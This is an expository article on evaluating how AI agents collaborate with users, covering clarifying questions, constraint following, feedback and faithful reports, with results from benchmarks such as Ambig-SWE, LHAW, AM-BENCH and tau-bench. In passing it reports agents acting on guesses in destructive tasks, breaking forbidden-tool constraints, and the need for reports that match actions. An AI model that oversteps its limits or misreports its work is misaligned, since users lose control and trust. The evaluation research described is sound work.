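# Evaluating human-agent collaboration: clarifying questions, instruction following, feedback and honest explanation

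## What an evaluation of human-agent collaboration measures

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools, such as a terminal, a browser or a database. In many tests, the agent gets complete instructions, works alone and has its result checked. People seldom give work to others this way. They leave out information, set rules, change their minds partway through and want to know afterwards what happened. An evaluation of human-agent collaboration includes a person, or a program that simulates one, and scores both how the agent deals with that person and whether it completes the task.

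Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to remove duplicate customers from her company's database without changing archived records, and then send her a report. She does not say what counts as a duplicate. It could mean two records with the same email address, or two with the same name and postal address, though the second reading would merge a father and son who share a name and a house. She means the first, and would say so at once if asked. About halfway through, she sees that the agent is keeping the newer record of each pair and tells it to keep the older one, because the invoices refer to that one.

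An evaluator can score four behaviours in this job. One is asking clarifying questions. The task is underspecified, meaning that the instructions leave out something the agent needs. The agent has to notice the gap and deal with it before it deletes anything. A clarifying question here seeks information or permission that the task depends on, so asking the manager whether she would like a bar chart in her report does not count.

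Another is following instructions. The ban on touching archived records is a constraint, meaning one checkable rule about how the agent must work or what the result must look like. An agent that obeys it in the first minute can easily break it an hour later by writing a single command that cleans up the whole table.

The manager's correction tests whether the agent adapts to feedback. It applies to the pairs still to come and, though she didn't say so, to those the agent has already merged the wrong way round. An agent that only changes how it merges the remaining pairs leaves half the work wrong.

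Faithfulness is the degree to which the agent's account matches what it did, or its stated reasons match what drove its choice. The number of deletions in the agent's report should match the number it made. If the agent damaged three archived records and restored them from a backup, the manager would want to read about it. She may also ask why the agent treated two particular records as one customer.

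Two agents might handle the missing definition differently. One asks the manager which rule she means, waits for the answer and merges by email address. The other merges by email address straight away, because that is the usual way to do it. Both handle everything else well, so their final databases are identical, and a program that compares them with the correct database passes both. Yet the second agent deleted customer records on a guess, and it would have deleted the wrong ones if the manager had meant the other rule. Repeating the test may not expose this, because a model that makes the same guess every time will be right on every run if the author of the task happened to pick the rule that matches its guess.

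### The parts of an evaluation

Any evaluation of this kind has five parts: a task, an environment, an agent, a user and a scorer. The task has a complete specification, but the agent starts with only part of it. If the task involves duplicates, for example, its author has to define what counts as one so that the user can answer the agent's question about it and the scorer can recognise the right result.

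The environment is whatever the agent acts on. Here that would be a copy of the customer database and a mail system that doesn't deliver messages. The evaluator resets both to the same state before each run.

An agent is a model inside a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, manages its context and runs its loop of actions. The harness affects how well the agent can collaborate. If it has no way to send a message in the middle of a run, the model can't ask a question then. If it trims old messages to save space, the rule about archived records may drop out of the model's context before the model issues the dangerous command. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, and a comparison between two models in different harnesses is hard to interpret.

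The user can be a real person but is usually a simulated user, a program that is most often another language model with a prompt. The simulated user needs to have the email rule, reveal it when the agent asks, and object about the older records at the right moment. If it reveals the rule unasked, the evaluation no longer tests whether the agent asks.

The scorer uses two kinds of evidence, the verifier's result and the trajectory. A verifier is code that checks the final state of the environment against the correct outcome, in this case that the right rows are gone and the archived rows are unchanged. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including its messages, tool calls, tool results and final state. *REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, writes the sequence of observations and actions as $\tau = (o_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{T-1}, o_T)$, where each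 $o$ is something the agent observed and each $a$ is something it did. It computes task success as $V(s_T)$, which is 1 or 0 and depends only on the final state $s_T$. A run in which the agent guesses correctly therefore gets the same task score as one in which it asks the manager and reaches the same final state, because the question is recorded in $\tau$ and does not affect $V(s_T)$.

Simple code can check some facts about the trajectory, such as whether the agent deleted anything before its first message to the user. Other facts require interpretation, such as whether the agent's question concerned the definition of a duplicate, or whether its report leaves out something the manager would care about. For these, evaluators commonly use a model judge, a language model that grades a trajectory or an answer against written criteria. A verifier is repeatable but misses anything its author didn't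 think to check, while a model judge can assess more but may misread what it grades. Evaluating most of the four behaviours requires both. If an agent overwrites an archived record and then restores it, it has broken the constraint, but a check of the final database won't detect this.

### Where the standard comes from

Whether the agent that guessed did anything wrong depends on what an agent should do when it is unsure. No verifier can determine that, but two of the companies that build the leading models have published answers that an evaluator can start from.

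OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, tells the model to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question to the user. The model should first try to find the missing information itself, from the conversation, files or the web, and ask the user only if it remains unsure. If the question would be trivial, it should state an assumption that the user can correct. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear, the model should attempt the task and say what further information would help, if possible asking and starting work at the same time. In one of the document's examples, a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, and the model should assume Rochester, New York, and offer to look at another Rochester. In another, a user wants help with a Valentine's card, and the model should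 ask what sort of card, since a completely generic one wouldn't be useful.

Stricter rules apply to deleting records than to asking questions. OpenAI ranks its instructions by who can override them, and its advice on asking is a guideline, the lowest rank, which context alone can override. In one example, a developer wants some code translated and tells the model to output only code, so asking where the code will run counts as a fault. The rules on side effects have the highest rank, and neither a developer nor a user can override them. In OpenAI's example of these rules, which closely resembles the case of the duplicate customers, a user wants old promotional emails deleted and unread newsletters cancelled. In the good reply, the model offers to show a list before it unsubscribes from anything, and to archive the emails so that the user can get them back. In the bad reply, it starts deleting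 in bulk. By that standard, the agent that merged customers on a guess fell short, unless it could easily undo the merge. OpenAI also warns that people who have to confirm every trivial step may get into the habit of confirming everything.

These passages date from October 2025. OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits and some small, unspecified edits, but no change specifically about when to ask.

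Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. It says Claude should look for the most plausible reading of a request and ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but it also counts checking in or asking more than necessary on simple agentic tasks as a fault. It is more definite about timing. Claude should raise concerns before it takes on a task, much as a surgeon with doubts should decline an operation rather than stop partway through. For the customer database, this suggests asking before the first merge.

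Both companies are firmer about the fourth behaviour, giving a true account. OpenAI expects the model to be forthright about its actions, especially anything a reasonable user might find surprising, and to give a readable account of side effects that the request did not clearly imply. Askell and Carlsmith also want the reasoning Claude shows to reflect the reasoning that actually drives its behaviour.

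Neither company quantifies "trivial", "simple" or "genuine ambiguity", so an evaluator has to turn these words into rules before anyone can score with them. Microsoft's *Pattern 10A*, design guidance under the heading "Disambiguate before acting", does at least require the designers, together with an AI specialist, to set the level of uncertainty that triggers a question. It also makes the demanding assumption that the system can compute its own uncertainty and list the likely interpretations.

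A threshold on uncertainty alone is probably too crude, because the stakes also matter. *Act or Clarify?* (2026), a study of when people ask for clarification, combines the two in a quantity called expected regret, which is how much someone stands to lose by acting now instead of with full information. In a simple case this is the chance $p$ that the best guess is wrong, times the loss $L$ if it is, and asking is worthwhile when $pL$ exceeds the burden $c$ of the question. Say the agent is 70% sure that the manager means matching email addresses, so $p = 0.3$, and a question takes five minutes of her time. If the agent deletes records for good and a mistake would take 200 minutes to repair, the expected loss is 60 minutes and it should ask. If it is equally uncertain but only marks records as inactive, and a mistake would take ten minutes to reverse, the expected loss is three minutes and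 it should go ahead and state its assumption. The study's two experiments suggest that people behave roughly this way, asking in proportion to the risk of a substantial loss, which gives the rule some support from outside the AI companies.

The arithmetic still needs values for $L$ and $c$, and an evaluator who gives marks for questions has chosen them, even if nobody wrote them down. Giving a mark for every question sets $c$ at zero. A scorer that rewards only questions would fail the third agent, which marks records as inactive and opens with a message stating its assumption, although OpenAI's text seems to permit this. An evaluator must also decide whether to tell the agent the rule. The test measures obedience if the rule is in the agent's instructions, and the agent's own judgement if it is not. In the second case, the marks may favour whichever company's norms are closest to the evaluator's.

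OpenAI has built a test from its Model Spec, and in results from March 2026 it reported compliance of 72% for the older GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover everything from personality to tone, so a builder can learn little from them about how well either model judges when to ask a clarifying question.

The problem of weighing a good result against the bother of getting it is older than language models. In 1997 Marilyn Walker, Diane Litman, Candace Kamm and Alicia Abella published PARADISE, a framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems such as telephone timetable services. They measured task success with kappa ($\kappa$), a statistic for agreement corrected for chance, by comparing the facts the system ended up with (departure city, destination, time) with the facts the caller had in mind. They also measured the burden of the dialogue with counts $c_i$, such as the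 number of utterances and the number of repairs, and defined performance as $\alpha N(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i N(c_i)$, where $N$ puts the different measures on a common scale. The weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ came from a regression on how satisfied callers said they were, so the callers in effect determined how much an extra question lowered the score. According to *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, an essay on testing chat assistants, the training of chatbots later favoured immediate answers over questions, because human raters judged single replies in isolation and the benefit of a question would only appear several turns later. The same essay describes a newer proposal to measure an agent's usefulness against the effort its user puts in, a trade-off similar to the one in PARADISE. Well-known agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench, in which agents fix faults in real software, had no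 user. They gave the agent a fixed specification and checked the finished code. Later benchmarks included a simulated user. In tau-bench (2024), a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and in REALCLI, Liu and colleagues run the same tasks with and without a scripted user.

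## Designing tasks that leave out information the agent needs

To test whether an agent notices missing information, an evaluator has to leave out a detail and then show that the agent needs it. If the agent can find the detail in a file, or if every sensible reading of the request leads to the same result, it has no reason to ask, so its not asking doesn't show whether it noticed the gap.

Most builders start from a task that already has complete instructions and a verifier. For the duplicate customers, the complete request would define a duplicate as two records with the same email address. The builder runs agents on this request first, because an agent that can't merge records correctly with the definition will fail later for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Then the builder deletes the definition, or replaces it with a vague phrase like "obvious duplicates", and runs the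 agents again. If they still merge the right records, they can guess or look up the answer, and the task doesn't require a question.

The last step is to put the definition back and confirm that the agents succeed again. This check is needed because a language model usually shortens the request, and it may have dropped the rule about archived records along with the definition. The evaluator should add the definition to the shortened request, or have the user supply it as an answer, because rerunning the original request would not reveal the missing rule.

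### An early case in coding

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to SWE-bench Verified, 500 SWE-bench tasks whose bug reports human annotators had judged complete enough to work from. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a summary too abstract to solve the problem from. Agents then worked from the full report, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a simulated user who had the full report. All six models did significantly better with the user than with the summary alone, but significantly worse than with the full report. With the user, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report score and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

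The models almost never asked questions unless their instructions pushed them to, so the researchers made asking compulsory for this comparison. In a separate test, they made it optional and mixed full reports in with the summaries. Under the strongest encouragement to ask, Llama asked questions about 94% of the summaries and 93% of the full reports. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about 82% of the summaries and 3% of the full reports. A test needs complete requests as controls to distinguish these two agents. *Ask or Assume*, a later study on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, used separate agents to look for missing information and to write code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, that system resolved 69.4% of the tasks.

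Two details of Ambig-SWE complicate its results. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes supplied missing details from memory. In one run, it used conventions for two-digit years to correctly assume what the summary had left out. When tasks are public, details missing from the request may still be in the model's training data. The simulated user also had information about which files needed changing, which the full report did not necessarily include, so agents could get more information from the user than the rewriting had removed.

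### Removing one piece at a time

A summary removes so much at once that nobody can say which omission caused a failure. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, remove one or two short pieces of text instead. A language model marks the pieces that could go and sorts them into goals (what to produce), constraints, inputs (which file or data source) and context. It also scores each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality, meaning whether the task fails if the agent uses the wrong value, and for guessability. A piece's priority is

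$$\text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability}).$$

The exact name of an output file is critical and impossible to guess, so it scores 1. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder scores 0.5. The model then deletes the piece of information, or replaces it with a vague phrase ("the file") or a generic one ("an appropriate color").

These scores are only predictions, so the researchers ran agents several times on each altered task. They call a task outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if some runs succeed and the end states differ, and benign if all runs reach the same successful end state. If all runs fail in the same way, the deletion may have created a different task that is still complete. For example, removing the age range from a request to find users aged 18 to 34 leaves a complete request for all users, and an agent that lists them all has done what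 the user asked. A model judge looks for such cases, and the researchers discard them as new tasks. Of 233 deletions in office tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated firm, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. More than a third of the deletions were therefore doubtful grounds for blaming an agent that didn't ask.

The published labels are based on only three runs. An agent that guesses correctly one time in five will fail three times in a row about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$), and the task will look outcome-critical. The label also depends on the agent. On 31 outcome-critical versions of software repair tasks, GPT-5.2 never succeeded without asking, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of them in at least one of three tries. An evaluator who adds a new model should repeat the trials with it.

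Pu and colleagues then gave agents an ask_user tool for questioning a simulated user who had the removed details. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved at least once in three tries, for tool-use tasks from MCP-Atlas and repair tasks from SWE-Bench Pro.

| Benchmark | Model | Complete request | With gap | With gap and ask_user | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
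| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63 |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73 |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88 | 69 | 91 | 81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 79 | 79 | 11 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 93 | 69 | 73 | 12 |
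| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 87 | 73 | 72 | 0 |

On MCP-Atlas, the tool restored roughly half of the lost success, somewhat more for Sonnet and less for Flash. In a second breakdown in the paper, Gemini 3 Pro is at 77% with the tool. On the repair tasks, only GPT-5.2 asked often, and only it gained much. The agents' instructions included a warning that information might be missing, so agents without that warning would probably ask less.

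Agents recovered much less of their lost success in TheAgentCompany, where average success was 66% with complete requests, 30% with gaps, and 37% with gaps and the tool. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 87% of its runs but gained only 6.5 points. Its questions may not have asked for the missing information, or it may have struggled with the tasks even after a good answer. Putting the missing text back into the shortened request would help distinguish these explanations.

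It also matters whether a task deletes information or replaces it with a vague phrase. Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of the office tasks with a deletion but only 19.2% of those with a vague phrase. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase often leads an agent to make a confident wrong assumption, while a deletion may leave a gap that the agent can notice.

### Gaps in goals, context and constraints

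*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compares different kinds of gap within the same tasks. Each of its 48 tasks, adapted from two earlier benchmarks, has seven versions: one complete, and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the complete request asks for the number of lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal gives only the file's location. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the variants and the researchers reviewed them.

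Five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and GLM-5.3) attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. Code checked separately for completion (the agent produced the required output and followed the required steps) and compliance (it didn't open or do anything forbidden). A run needed both to count as a success. Nobody answered the agents' questions, but the last column of the table estimates, using a method explained below, how often the agents would have succeeded if someone had.

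| Version | Completion (%) | Compliance (%) | Success (%) | Runs that asked (%) | Estimated success with answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
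| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

Across the ambiguous and missing versions combined, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but cut compliance by 73.0, so checking only the finished work would miss nearly all the harm they cause. Unclear context cut completion by 51.3 points and added the most tokens, about 67,000 to a run that averaged 107,000 with the complete request, probably because agents searched through candidate sources.

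The drop for unclear goals overstates how badly the agents behaved, because an agent that asked a question and then waited for a reply counts as not having completed the task. Agents asked a question in almost a third of the runs with a missing goal.

The drop for constraints needs even more careful interpretation, because the variants do more than leave out a rule. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete request bans tools that expose credentials, and the descriptions of two such tools say that the agent doesn't need them. The version with a missing constraint deletes the ban, makes the descriptions neutral and adds advice to use any validation material that seems useful. An agent that follows this advice breaks a rule it has never seen, so the 4.7% compliance rate is weak evidence that agents are careless about permissions. The ambiguous version, where compliance was 46.6%, is a fairer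 test because it still forbids the agent to retrieve clearly secret material.

Agents may have asked about constraints in so few runs because an agent can tell when it has no goal, but nothing in the task suggests an unstated ban. A task designer who removes a constraint should leave the agent some reason to suspect one. In the customer database, for example, a column could mark some records as archived.

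Missing information also changed how the agents ranked. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with complete requests but the lowest average rates across the six altered versions. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success rate on those versions by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1 points. Agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

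### Estimating the value of asking without a simulated user

A simulated user adds its own behaviour to the results, since a more forthcoming one makes every question look more useful. Huang and colleagues avoid this with a substitution. For each run, let $J$ be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if not, let $C$ be 1 if the agent asked for anything relevant to the task and 0 if not, and let $F$ be the share of successes when the same model and harness had the complete request. The estimated outcome is

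$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)J + CF.$$

A run without a question keeps its result. A run with a question gets the agent's average result on the complete task.

Suppose an agent attempts the customer job three times without the definition of a duplicate. In the first run it asks for the definition and stops. In the second it guesses email addresses and succeeds, and in the third it guesses names and fails. Its observed success rate is 1/3. With the complete request it succeeds in two runs out of three, so $F = 2/3$. Only the first run's score changes, from 0 to 2/3, because the agent asked only in that run. The estimate is $(2/3 + 1 + 0)/3 = 5/9$, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the agent had also asked in the second run before guessing correctly, that run's score would drop from 1 to 2/3 and the estimate would be 4/9.

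The method assumes that the user's answer supplies all the missing information and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. An agent that asks only for a file name gets credit as if the user had also explained the goal and the rules. The estimate also leaves out any violation the agent commits before asking. The estimates are best read as rough upper bounds, because LHAW's results suggest that the assumption is optimistic. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its MCP-Atlas runs but reached only 74%, when full restoration would have put it close to 100%.

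Even so, when a constraint was missing, estimated success rose from zero to only 3.2%. Agents had asked questions in just 4% of the failed runs that complete information could have fixed, compared with 37% when a goal was missing.

### Requests that are wrong rather than incomplete

Users also give false information. The sales manager might tell the agent to delete freely because last night's backup is safe, when no backup ran. In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested false premises like this and three other faults: an unclear intention, a missing or muddled parameter, and an ambiguous expression. They kept a task only if at least two of three moderately capable models could solve it without the fault. Seven models then attempted the request without the fault, the faulty request, and the faulty request with questions allowed.

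On operating-system and database tasks, each kind of fault reduced success rates by 41% to 50% relative to the clean versions, averaged across models. On tasks that used web services through an API, the reductions ranged from 13% for ambiguous expressions to 34% for false premises. Three of the seven models did better on the API tasks when the wording was ambiguous than when it was clean. Many of those ambiguities probably removed nothing the agent needed, a problem that a trial of each altered task is meant to detect.

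Allowing questions helped on the operating-system and database tasks. DeepSeek V3.2's success rate on parameter faults rose from 46% to 69%, compared with 85% on clean requests. On the API tasks, allowing questions made results worse, by about 25 points for ambiguous expressions. Bao and colleagues attribute this partly to agents that stopped following the strict format for API calls once they could converse, and partly to agents that gave up when they hit technical errors. If asking a question doesn't restore an agent's success, the cause may therefore be how the agent handles the conversation rather than a flaw in the task.

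### Whether real users leave out the same things

Deleting a phrase from a complete request can leave a sentence that hardly any real user would write. In one of LHAW's examples, the original request was to centre the values in a spreadsheet horizontally, and after the deletion it reads "Make sure all cell values are in their cells". An agent that asks about this request may be reacting to the odd wording rather than to the missing information.

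Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with real reports that annotators had marked as underspecified. The real reports contained more code, error messages, steps to reproduce the fault, links and half-finished sentences. People who leave out something essential often include plenty of other detail, which probably makes the gap harder to spot than in a bare summary. They still used summaries, because a report that was vague from the start has no complete version. Without one, an evaluator can't measure how much the missing information hurt the agent's performance, and the simulated user has no reliable source for its answers.

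A compromise is to learn from real reports what people leave out, then remove the same kinds of information from complete reports. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) used annotators' notes on 112 badly underspecified reports to sort the missing information into six categories. GPT-5 then rewrote complete reports to remove information in some of these categories, and the researchers checked 50 rewrites by hand for accuracy and plausibility. Their agent's success rate fell from 43.8% on the complete reports to 23.7% on the rewritten ones.

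They conclude that the information people omit most often isn't what affects success most, but their figures conflict. Omitting error information, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, had the largest effect. In their table, error information is missing from 65% of the reports and expected behaviour from 33%, but in their text these figures are swapped. If the table is right, the most common omission is also the most damaging. *RealSWE (2026)*, which tests coding agents on realistic requests, instead suggests prioritising the desired behaviour for a bug fix and the motivation for a new feature. Because the evidence is unsettled, builders would do better to study what their own users leave out than to rely on a general ranking.

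Users also reasonably leave out some details because they expect the agent to know them already. *iPrefBench (2026)*, a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, combines details that the agent can infer from the user's past activity with details that only the user can supply. If a user has gone to the same restaurant every Friday for a year, a booking request that doesn't name the restaurant is not a fair test of whether the agent asks for missing information.

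## Building a simulated user

When an agent asks the sales manager what counts as a duplicate, the simulated user playing the manager has to answer. The evaluator must decide where to store the email rule, what makes the simulated user reveal it, and how to handle questions the evaluator didn't anticipate. Four designs are common.

The simplest simulated user is a tool that returns stored answers. The builder writes a list of facts, and a program or a model compares each of the agent's questions with the list. If a question matches a fact, the tool returns the stored text. Otherwise, it returns a standard refusal. HiL-Bench, which tests whether agents ask for help when they need it, gives agents such a tool. The tool can't make anything up, but it only responds to questions, so it would never object that the agent is keeping the newer records.

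A scripted user, like the one in REALCLI, can send the agent a message without waiting for a question. The script contains fixed messages with triggers, such as "after the first merge, tell the agent to keep the older record". Scripts are easy to repeat, but they can't answer unforeseen questions, and a trigger may never fire if the agent does the work in an unusual order.

A language model prompted with a goal and a persona can answer almost any question, but it may also invent a company policy or reveal the email rule before the agent asks about it.

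The remaining design starts from a recording of a real person working with an agent. The builder works out what the person wanted and what prompted each message, so that the simulated user can make the same demands of a new agent when they apply. This design requires suitable recordings, and the new agent will soon act differently from the recorded one.

### A tau-bench conversation, step by step

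*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates the user by prompting a language model. In one of its published conversations, GPT-4o is the agent of an online shop and GPT-4 is the customer.

In the hidden instruction, the customer is Yusuf Rossi, who has a Philadelphia zip code. He wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with coloured backlighting, he will take one with no backlight. He is detail-oriented and wants everything done in one go.

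The agent sees none of this. It has the shop's policy and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. The policy requires it to identify the customer, list the details of any change and get an explicit yes. It can use the exchange tool only once per order, so it must first collect all the items and remind the customer to check that the list is complete.

The customer opens by asking about "a couple of exchanges". The agent asks for his email address, which isn't in his instruction, so he declines and gives his name and zip code instead. The agent finds his account and asks what he wants to exchange, and he describes only the keyboard. The agent looks up the order and the stock, finds no keyboard that meets all his wishes, and offers one with no backlight and one with a white backlight. He picks the one with no backlight, as his instruction requires, and confirms. The agent then calls the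 exchange tool for the keyboard alone, which changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". When he brings up the thermostat, the agent finds a suitable one, gets his confirmation and calls the tool again. The tool returns an error because the order's status is no longer "delivered", and the agent transfers him to a human.

The scorer compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, in this case a single exchange of both items. The score is

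$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the databases are identical and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed, such as a refund amount. The thermostat is missing from the exchange, so the agent scores zero.

Yao and colleagues reasonably blame the agent, since the customer had mentioned more than one exchange and the agent ignored the policy. But the simulated customer made the mistake easier to make. It was supposed to want everything settled in one go, yet it named one item at a time and approved the first exchange. The same agent might have passed if the customer had named both items at once. The customer's wording also varies from run to run, so the task's difficulty can vary too.

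This check works only if each task has one correct final database. If an instruction didn't specify a payment method, for example, the customer could choose a different one each time. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those where agents rarely or never succeeded. Even so, of 40 failures they examined by hand, four came from typos or ambiguities in the customer's instruction. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a corrected subset of the airline tasks, leaves out tasks whose answer keys contradicted the airline's policy, for instance by including cancellations the policy forbids. The check also passes an agent that makes the right exchange without the customer's confirmation.

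### Letting the user act

Yusuf Rossi could only talk to the agent, but in technical support the customer often has to do part of the work. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain where the simulated user has 30 tools for reading and changing a mock phone. The agent has its own tools for the phone company's systems.

In one task, the simulated user plays John Smith, a customer whose phone has no service. Before the conversation starts, code switches on airplane mode and dislodges the SIM card. The agent can't see the phone, so it asks him to check for airplane mode and signal bars. The simulated user calls a status tool, which shows that airplane mode is on and the SIM card is invalid, but the user reports only what the agent asked about. The agent has him switch airplane mode off. There is still no signal, so the agent asks about the SIM card and has him reinsert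 it. The scorer then checks whether the phone is connected.

The tools also keep the simulated user accurate, because it can read the phone's state instead of imagining it. Two annotators checked each conversation in a sample for mistakes by the simulated user, played by GPT-4.1. They found mistakes in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of retail and 16% of telecom. Mistakes that made the task impossible occurred in 13%, 12% and 6%, respectively. Barres and colleagues credit the tools for the lower rates in telecom, though the domains also differ in other ways and the telecom sample had only 50 conversations.

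Shared control also lets an evaluator measure how much difficulty is added when the agent has to work through another person. Barres and colleagues reran the telecom tasks with the agent operating the phone directly. Success rates were lower when the agent had to guide the user instead, by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini, both models from 2025.

Sierra released tau3-bench, the latest version of its benchmark series, in March 2026. Harbor's packaged copy, *tau3-bench* (2026), has 375 tasks in four domains. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the release adds a banking domain, where the agent must search 698 internal documents, and corrects many of the older tasks. The simulated user changes most in the new voice tests, where it calls from noisy places and talks over the agent instead of always waiting its turn, as it does in the text versions. In Sierra's *τ-voice*, a separate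 language model decides every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt, give way or make a brief sound to show it is listening.

### What the user knows and when it reveals it

The builder has to write down what the simulated user doesn't know as well as what it knows. In another tau-bench conversation, the agent asked for an email address that the instruction didn't contain, and the simulated customer made one up. The lookup failed, and the agent had to ask for a name and zip code instead. Instructions in tau2-bench have a separate entry for unknown information, and one retail customer's entry includes that he doesn't remember his email address. Under the general prompt, the simulated user must also treat anything missing from its instructions as unknown.

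*SWE-INTERACT (2026)*, a coding benchmark, gives its simulated developer much more information. Whenever the agent sends a message, the developer receives a snapshot of the agent's changes and can search and read the files, so it can answer unforeseen questions from the actual code. The danger, as in Ambig-SWE, is that the simulated developer has information the real user wouldn't, which makes the agent's questions look more useful than they are.

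The prompt in tau2-bench tells the simulated user to wait for the agent to ask before giving specific information. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has more elaborate rules for timing. Its simulated traveller starts with only the basics of a trip, such as needing a flight and a hotel. It hints at a preference when the agent asks about the right subject, or at a randomly chosen one after several turns without progress. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight might say that a packed schedule makes short transit times important. The builders wrote and checked these hints in advance, so the preferences stay fixed however the conversation goes.

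An evaluator who lets the simulated user volunteer information has to record whether each fact was volunteered or given in answer to a question. With one answer allowed per part of the trip, 27.3% of the traveller's preferences came out in conversations with GPT-4o and 28.9% in those with the much smaller Qwen3-8B. But GPT-4o drew out 24.1% of the preferences by asking, and Qwen3-8B only 11.2%. The rest came from the traveller's unprompted hints, so the combined figure doesn't show the difference in how well the two models asked. Claude 4 Sonnet drew out the most by asking, at 26.3%.

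Real users also give bad answers. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses six simulated personas built from five dimensions: how much of the needed information the user gives, and how truthful, consistent, cooperative and specific the user is. The table illustrates how each persona might answer when the agent asks the sales manager what counts as a duplicate.

| Persona | Possible reply | Next step under the benchmark's rule |
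|---|---|---|
| Precise | Two records with the same email address. | Proceed |
| Partial or vague | The ones that are obviously the same person. | Ask again |
| Off-focus | I need the report by Friday. | Ask again |
| Contradictory | Same email. Actually, go by name, but only if the emails match or don't. | Ask again |
| Factually wrong | Same email, since every record has one. (Many don't.) | Ask again |
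| Refusal | Just get on with it. | Proceed |

Luo and colleagues tested chat models on 6,120 dialogues built this way, and the models tended to answer too early. Their rule for refusals suits chat answers better than database changes. If the manager won't define a duplicate, the agent should still choose a change it can undo, such as marking records as inactive.

The builder also has to decide how the simulated user reacts when the agent gets something wrong. John Smith's instruction is to follow the agent's advice but show mild frustration after the first failed attempt. Without such guidance, language models often let mistakes pass. In tau-bench, one customer approved the agent's lamp recommendation without checking it against her requirements. *User Simulation in Practice* (Gohsen, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition between debating systems in which the simulated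 opponent rarely objected when a system argued for the wrong side, and sometimes switched sides itself. Gohsen and colleagues recommend having the simulated user assess each reply before responding. They also suggest repeating conversations, preferably with different simulated users, so that one user's mistakes don't decide the result.

Finally, the simulated user needs a rule for when to stop. In tau2-bench, it ends the conversation with one of three markers, depending on whether it has reached its goal, the agent has transferred it to someone else, or its instructions no longer cover the situation. Most benchmarks also limit the number of turns, such as to 20 in UserBench. When Sierra audited its simulated users, one common fault was ending the conversation too early, which can cause an agent to fail a task it had no chance to finish.

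### Rebuilding real developer sessions

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) based its simulated users on 109 recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents, selected from 11,260. Fixed rules removed sessions with too little conversation or code, and a language model then rejected those that depended on resources such as private accounts or live services. For each remaining session, another agent restored the code to its original state, wrote tests, and wrote a prompt for the simulated developer describing the original developer's goals and what had prompted each later message.

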